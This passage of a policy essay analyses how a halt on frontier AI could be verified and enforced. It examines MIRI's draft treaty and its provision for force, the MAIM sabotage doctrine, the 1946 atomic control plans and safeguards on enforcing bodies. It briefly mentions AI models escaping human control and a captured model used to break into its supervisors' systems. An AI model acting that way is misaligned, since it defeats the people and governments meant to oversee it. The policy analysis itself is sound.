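MIRI's draft treaty includes nearly all of these responses and sets deadlines for the first ones. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, allows ten days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council can call for challenge inspections, up to 20 a year in any one country. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

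Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to try. Except in emergencies, the member must first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or to retaliate.

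Scher and colleagues justify the threat of force by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which they extend to pre-emptive action. That reading is contested, because the article allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most treaties leave the threat of force unstated, but they think that stating it strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to limit. It does seem likely to strengthen deterrence for a small country, but it is harder to imagine the United States or China promising in writing to accept an air strike on its own soil.

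The draft treaty would not let a member leave the way North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A departing member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision. It could still be attacked after leaving if it pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences North Korea faced did not stop it. They mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

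The draft also leaves existing chips intact, which keeps breakout time short. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft instead relies on gathering the chips in known places, where other governments could disable them quickly. That should help against a country that openly seizes its declared chips, but it does nothing about hidden ones.

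### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Another plan does without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try to build it. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a regime like this may arise by default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it.

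MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that the attack is pre-emptive rather than retaliatory. It also differs from a halt, because countries could keep improving their AI until they neared an agreed or implied line. The main example is AI that does AI research without human help. As a rival approached that line, other governments would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, and then to strikes on data centres.

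MIRI objects that nobody could monitor that line, because AI's share of the research grows gradually and no single step clearly crosses it. It adds that the last stretch might go too fast for anyone to react. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that most projections put months to years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid.

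The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing, because nobody attacks a power grid by accident, while AI companies move towards automated research every month as part of their ordinary business. No government has publicly threatened to enforce the line, and if the employees who signed the July 2026 letter are right, the companies are already close to it.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would be enough. In two series of war games, its analyst regularly saw the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects, but never saw this stop AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centres are hard to hide or bury, that security at most laboratories is poor, and that a state could block the chip supply for months or years. They think MAIM is useful even if it only slows a rival down, because the rival has to spend money on protection, which reveals its intentions.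 This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is a weaker answer to a rival that expects to win everything if it finishes its project.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat would deter at all. A government that gives in loses its project, and one that ignores the threat loses at most the same project, so it has nothing to lose by continuing. Escalation could change that by threatening things besides the project, but it would also make war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and some of them may not. It also predicts that progress in hardware and algorithms would make any such regime temporary, though it acknowledges that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation too. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that critics blame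 MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney dispute the premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that the United States and China seem to be only months apart, so neither may be able to win a decisive lead, in which case neither has enough reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a few months into an unbeatable lead. There is little evidence for either view, so a government would have to act on a guess.

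The two plans are more similar than they seem. MIRI would fix MAIM by drawing the line much earlier, at large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor. Its draft treaty does roughly that and backs the limit with force. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless those rivals could detect and stop violations, and they want MAIM to grow into a system with inspections. A treaty makes the line clearer and gives an innocent government a way to prove its innocence before anyone attacks. Without a treaty, governments have the same missiles and computer worms but know less about when to use them.

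### When the enforcer is the cheat

Both plans work best against weak countries. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats states that pursue forbidden weapons, and the draft adds Iraq. None of the three could have destroyed American cities when the United States first sanctioned or bombed it. The American and Chinese governments are the best able to run a covert project, and they would also lead the enforcement.

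The formal procedures mostly fail in that case. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution. The draft's Executive Council decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding that it had cheated. Read literally, the rules would also let either country block a finding that its own Protective Action was unjustified. If one struck the other, the attacker would consider the strike lawful, the target would consider it aggression, and no body could settle the dispute.

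The Security Council has struggled to respond to cheating even when no permanent member is the suspect. In 1992 its members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace. They agreed at first on disarming Iraq, but according to Roberts, some came to care more about trading with Iraq or resisting American dominance. Other countries took little interest in violations far from home, with Middle Eastern governments doing little about North Korea and East Asian ones little about Iraq. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. Roberts looked back over four decades and found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, except where the cheating government had changed, as in Russia.

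MIRI's team calls its answer "verification at gunpoint". Leaders who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone would tell a suspected country to prove its innocence or lose its data centres, and they would be willing to carry out the threat. Between two nuclear powers, that threat is credible only if the leader making it fears the secret project more than a nuclear war. The accused leader would also have to believe that the other leader has this fear, and a leader who shared it would probably not have started the project.

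The realistic choices for an American president who caught China cheating, or a Chinese leader who caught the United States, would be to challenge the other government privately, sabotage its secret work or resume training. A challenge might work if the cheating government wanted something else badly enough, as Gorbachev wanted a nuclear treaty. Sabotage might delay the work by a few months. If both failed, the government that caught the cheating could end the halt by resuming training the same week, with chips and staff it had kept for permitted work.

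## Arrangements meant to remove the government's advantage

Because a great power is hard to punish, some planners have tried to prevent cheating by changing what a government may own and run. Such an arrangement can make a government less able to run a secret project, give it less reason to want one, or only make the project easier to notice. The most carefully argued example dates from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

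### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company in Tennessee, chaired the group. Its leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They began by trying to make inspection work, but after seven weeks they concluded unanimously that inspecting national atomic programmes would fail (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946).

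They started from the fact that most steps towards a nuclear power station are also steps towards a bomb. If governments could run any plant they liked and promised only not to make weapons, inspectors would have to judge what each lawful plant was really for. The inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, and good scientists would not want such an "immense and dreary task". A government that doubted its neighbour's word would also have a strong reason to start secret work of its own.

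The consultants therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine. They could also run research reactors and power stations under licence, using fuel the Authority had treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. Inspectors would not have to establish why anyone else was mining uranium, because "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal".

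This plan would have worked in all three ways. Governments would have had no lawful plants to divert, less reason to fear one another's programmes, and more trouble disguising a secret one. The consultants thought cheating would still be possible. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

The consultants also planned for the possibility that a government would seize the Authority's plants, which no guard force could prevent. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. The consultants estimated that a country would need about a year after a seizure to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972).

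### The Baruch Plan and the failure of the talks

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. In June 1946 he demanded guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He also reduced the Authority's control over mines, after mining executives told him that international ownership would be unmanageable. This weakened the best feature of the original plan, because inspectors would again have to find out where the ore from lawful national mines was going.

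Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy the existing ones within three months, then work out the means of control. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and predicted that the control body would interfere arbitrarily in countries' internal affairs. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks dragged on until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

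In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) think the Baruch Plan talks would have failed for any of several reasons. The order of the steps mattered more than the argument over the veto, since once a country broke the treaty the others could act against it however the Security Council voted. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States kept its bombs, so Washington could have learned one of Moscow's main secrets and then walked away. Stalin saw foreign inspectors as a threat and was set on having a bomb. Many American officials were lukewarm too, because they expected their monopoly to last for years. Oppenheimer later described the plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*.

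The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the Authority would have worked. A clearer problem was that the plan relied on uranium being scarce. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be too common for control of the mines to be practical. When governments set up the IAEA in 1957, they gave it the more limited job of checking programmes they owned themselves, which is roughly what the consultants had called hopeless. The consultants were too pessimistic about declared plants, where full IAEA inspection has a good record, but they were right to worry about inspectors who don't know what to look for, as Tarmiya later showed.

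### The 1946 reasoning applied to AI

A halt has one of the advantages the consultants wanted, because training above the cap is a violation whatever the model is for. But Barnard and colleagues classed a plant as dangerous if small changes in its operation would let it make bomb material. By that standard, a data centre with 100,000 chips used only to answer users' questions is dangerous, because its operator could start a forbidden training run by loading different software. Most plans for a halt leave such sites with companies or governments and send in inspectors.

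Moving AI facilities to an international body would be much harder than moving nuclear plants would have been in 1946, when the US government owned the American plants and few people depended on them. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development and that AI is already valuable in many industries. They add that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. That gives a government more reason to keep control of its AI.

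The dispute over which steps come first could also return. A halt would probably begin with countries declaring their chips, and China would have to reveal its stock, including smuggled chips. Meanwhile, American companies would keep the best existing models, which a halt would let them continue using. Chinese officials might see this much as Soviet officials saw the proposed uranium survey.

The table compares how the main proposals would affect a government's ability to cheat, its motive for cheating, and its chance of escaping notice.

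| Arrangement | Ability to cheat | Motive to cheat | Chance of escaping notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One international AI project | Lower while the project holds the chips and employs the experts | Lower for members that share the results | Lower, because national frontier work is illegal |
| Chips in sites watched by rivals | Lower only if the government can't seize the site | Little change | Lower at those sites |
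| Checks by courts and legislatures | Lower where these are independent | Little change | Somewhat lower |
| Warning of large training runs | No change | Lower, because open development is legal | Lower for runs on monitored chips |
| Parallel national safety rules | No change | Perhaps slightly lower | No change |
| Supervised shadow project | Higher if its methods leak | No change | Slightly lower, because inspectors know more |

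### A single international project

The closest modern counterpart to the Atomic Development Authority is a single, jointly run project with the exclusive right to develop frontier AI. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored project among the conditions for ending their proposed halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the same option and assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original restrictions. It says the project would require a level of coordination among states that may be unprecedented.

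A joint project could do more than inspections to weaken the motive to cheat. A government with a share in the results would gain less from a secret project and have less fear of falling behind. The project could also employ many of the few hundred people critical to frontier work, leaving fewer for anyone else to recruit.

But the people working on a joint project would learn the best methods and could take them home. Britain joined the Manhattan Project, and although a US law of 1946 cut off most of the cooperation, British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos still helped Britain test its own bomb in 1952. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, had also been passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A joint AI project would probably have several spies like him, and they could take a model as well as a design. If the project broke up, every member would be better prepared to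 race than before it joined. This would be less alarming if they had all learned about equally, which is the same reason the consultants wanted to spread the atomic plants around.

A smaller group would be easier to form. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that a national AI project would concentrate power, could undermine democracy and would make other states fear for their security. It proposes instead a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. That might stop the allies from racing one another, but China would be outside it and would have much the same reasons to fear for its security. A covert project run by an alliance would also be no better for a halt than one run by a single government, and it would have more territory to hide in.

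Centralising AI development also makes mistakes more harmful. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, warns that a national project under direct government control, if not cautious and secure enough, could harm national security more than leaving development to companies would. An international project would be harder to secure, since rival governments would have staff inside it.

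### The shadow project

The longer a halt lasts, the less its inspectors will know about what a cheating government could achieve. The consultants of 1946 had the same worry about atomic weapons. They wanted the Authority to do its own research on explosives, because only the best-informed body could tell which activities were dangerous. According to Wu, the Soviet Union and the other members of the UN commission never agreed on whether the Authority should have the right to do this research.

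The version for AI is the supervised "shadow" project that MIRI's governance team discusses, which would use only as many chips as a covert project might have. But the team's guess at that number covers a wide range. At the high end, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, or 6,000 times the cap in MIRI's draft. The authorities would have to run one of the largest AI projects in the world to learn what that worst case looks like.

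One member of the team compares the idea to chasing a ghost off a cliff and to hiring people to attack your own computer systems. He also points out that if international authorities could safely supervise such development, they could supervise ordinary development in the same way, and a halt might not be needed. This seems the most serious objection. Scientists can study a bomb design at length without setting off a bomb, but the surest way to find out what a model can do is to train it, and then somebody can steal it.

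A safer version would run only experiments well below the cap and use them to estimate what a larger run could do. The estimates would miss any ability that appears only in large models. But the experiments would show how fast training was becoming more efficient, which inspectors need to know to decide how many missing chips they can tolerate.

### Chips in sites that rivals watch

Gathering chips into declared sites makes them easier to watch, but the government that controls the surrounding territory can still seize them. Foreign inspectors living at the site would notice a seizure immediately but could not prevent it, so the arrangement works only if other governments have time to respond. With AI, they would not get the year's warning that the 1946 consultants expected. A government that seized a site with a million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about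 29 days.

Spreading the chips more evenly among countries, as the consultants proposed for atomic plants, would at least let rivals match whatever a government did after seizing the chips on its territory. It would also be very unpopular in Washington. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a tenth of the world's total. To make the two countries equal, the United States would have to send China millions of the chips it now tries to keep from it, or shut down most of its own.

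Each government could instead keep its spare chips in a third country or on its rival's territory. Its engineers could still use them remotely, but it could not seize them without sending in troops. This would limit its ability to cheat more than inspecting chips kept at home would. Governments might accept this for chips that nobody needs during a halt, but they are unlikely to accept it for the chips that run their hospitals and banks, since the host could cut off access in any dispute.

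### Checks inside a state

Legislatures and courts could make it harder for a government to exempt its own project. Ending the defence exemption would apply the 1946 principle inside a country. It would also make secret military training runs illegal, so an official who learned of one would not have to wonder whether a classified rule allowed it. A legislature could also refuse to fund such work, require ministers to certify each year that none was taking place, and send its own experts with security clearances into the agencies.

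American history gives some reason for caution about relying on a legislature's control of spending. In 1984 Congress barred US intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. Staff at the National Security Council kept the support going with private donations and the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. The operation lasted until late 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales. Congress's control of the budget didn't stop the operation, but it made the exposure a scandal and led to prosecutions. Two years would be long enough for several large AI training runs, but these would be much harder to fund with donations.

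The secret American framework for deciding which frontier models companies may release is a current test of domestic oversight. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system and reports that Congress and many organisations, including the think tank itself, have demanded its publication. The think tank doubts that the secrecy can last, but even a lawsuit has so far revealed little. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, but its auditors will have no power over the Pentagon.

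Even strong domestic checks would do little to reassure a rival. A Chinese official can't attend a closed hearing in Washington and has no strong reason to believe what American senators say about it. China has no independent courts or legislature that could restrain its leadership, so an American president might complain that such checks bind only the United States. The checks would still be useful to Americans who want their government to keep its word, and they would increase the number of officials who might report a violation.

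### Warning without a cap

A more modest agreement would let every government keep developing frontier AI if it declared large training runs in advance. Daley describes one between the United States and China. A training run on monitored chips that exceeded an agreed amount of computation would be illegal unless its developer had declared it and accepted monitoring. A joint secretariat would compare developers' records with lists of chips, and could ask for limited access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

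This doesn't stop a government from running a secret project, but it removes much of the motive, because a government that wants a better model can declare the run and would gain only surprise by hiding it. As in the 1946 plan, the undeclared act would itself be the violation.

Advance notice has a precedent in a 1988 agreement under which Washington and Moscow tell each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Satellites can detect an unannounced launch by its flash, but a training run produces no such signal, so an AI agreement based on advance notice would still need most of the monitoring that a halt needs.

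Daley concedes that a government expecting a decisive lead would have no reason to join his plan. The plan also needs help from other countries that host chips, and it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model. It would help a halt mainly as practice. After a few years of exchanging declarations, governments would know much more about each other's chips and about how often honest records contain mistakes.

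### Parallel rules without a treaty

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer to protect its own security, whatever the other country does. Officials and researchers would meet to share tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or escaping human control. He would share with an adversary a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer, even if it also made the model 2 per cent more capable. He opposes trading promises about safety for looser controls on chips, because he doubts that a government would take safety seriously if it had agreed to it as a concession.

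This approach avoids the verification problem because governments make no promises that they could secretly break. It might also slightly reduce the motive for secret work. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none, and that experts can often tell in conversation whether the other side has thought hard about a risk. His argument holds for precautions that a country would want anyway. For example, the Center for American Progress suggests that the United States might publish its research on controlling AI even if China published nothing, because an uncontrolled Chinese model would threaten Americans too.

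Sheehan's approach works much less well for a halt, which few governments would adopt alone. The Center for American Progress reports that in September Treasury Secretary Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If the American and Chinese governments both think this way, neither will stop on its own, however clearly it understands the danger. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

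### Who would control the enforcers

A body strong enough to stop governments from building frontier AI would have many of the advantages that make governments dangerous. It would know where the world's chips were and how good each country was at finding hidden ones. Its files would be confidential, and its staff would probably have legal immunity, as UN officials do for their official work. If it also ran the only lawful frontier project, it would own the best models in the world. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. Gromyko's fear of arbitrary action by the control body was therefore reasonable, even though it also suited Stalin's wish for a bomb.

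An AI authority would be more dangerous than the atomic one in one important way. The Atomic Development Authority would have produced material that still had to be turned into weapons, which the consultants expected to take about a year. A frontier model is useful as soon as training ends, so a director or a group of engineers who took control of one could use it the same day, perhaps to break into the systems of the governments meant to supervise them. Voters could not remove these people the way they can remove a president.

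The governments running the treaty could also gain an advantage without breaking its rules. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would dominate the Executive Council. If they stopped being rivals on this issue, they could relax the rules for themselves and keep enforcing them against everyone else. India or Brazil would then be at the permanent disadvantage that a halt was meant to prevent.

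In the 1940s, Barnard and colleagues wanted a UN body to oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They also wanted to leave as much work as possible to individual countries. In 1947 the UN commission proposed that the agency should own nuclear material only as a trustee for all the member states. The treaty, not the agency, would settle how plants and stockpiles were divided among countries. These limits are sensible, but no one has tested them on a body with such powers. Wu finds that this detail did nothing to soften Soviet opposition.

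The evidence for using rivals as inspectors is better. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The IAEA checks both countries' plants too. The system has lasted for more than three decades, but the two countries had already begun to reconcile when they set it up, and neither had a bomb to give up. Mutual inspection also protects other countries only while the two inspecting each other remain rivals.

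Dividing control among several governments makes abuse less likely and obstruction more likely. Suppose each of a council's five members has a 10 per cent chance in a given year of acting in bad faith, either by trying to misuse the council's powers or by blocking a justified action.

| Votes needed to act | Chance that bad-faith members can misuse the body | Chance that they can block a justified action |
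|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority looks best here only because the example assumes that members act independently. The members of the UN commission did not act independently in 1946. Ten of the twelve sided with the United States, so Soviet officials could expect to lose any majority vote and insisted on keeping the veto. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by requiring fewer votes for an inspection than for a military strike or a training run, since a misused inspection does limited harm. MIRI's draft instead requires unanimity even for an inspection.

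The most reliable safeguard may be to let the enforcers inspect but bar them from training models. An inspectorate without its own frontier model has much less power to abuse. The 1946 consultants would have objected that such a body soon becomes too ignorant to recognise a new danger. This ignorance would matter less when counting chips and checking that they are switched off than when judging whether a piece of research is forbidden. The problem would get worse each year of a halt, as inspectors fell further behind any secret team that was still learning.
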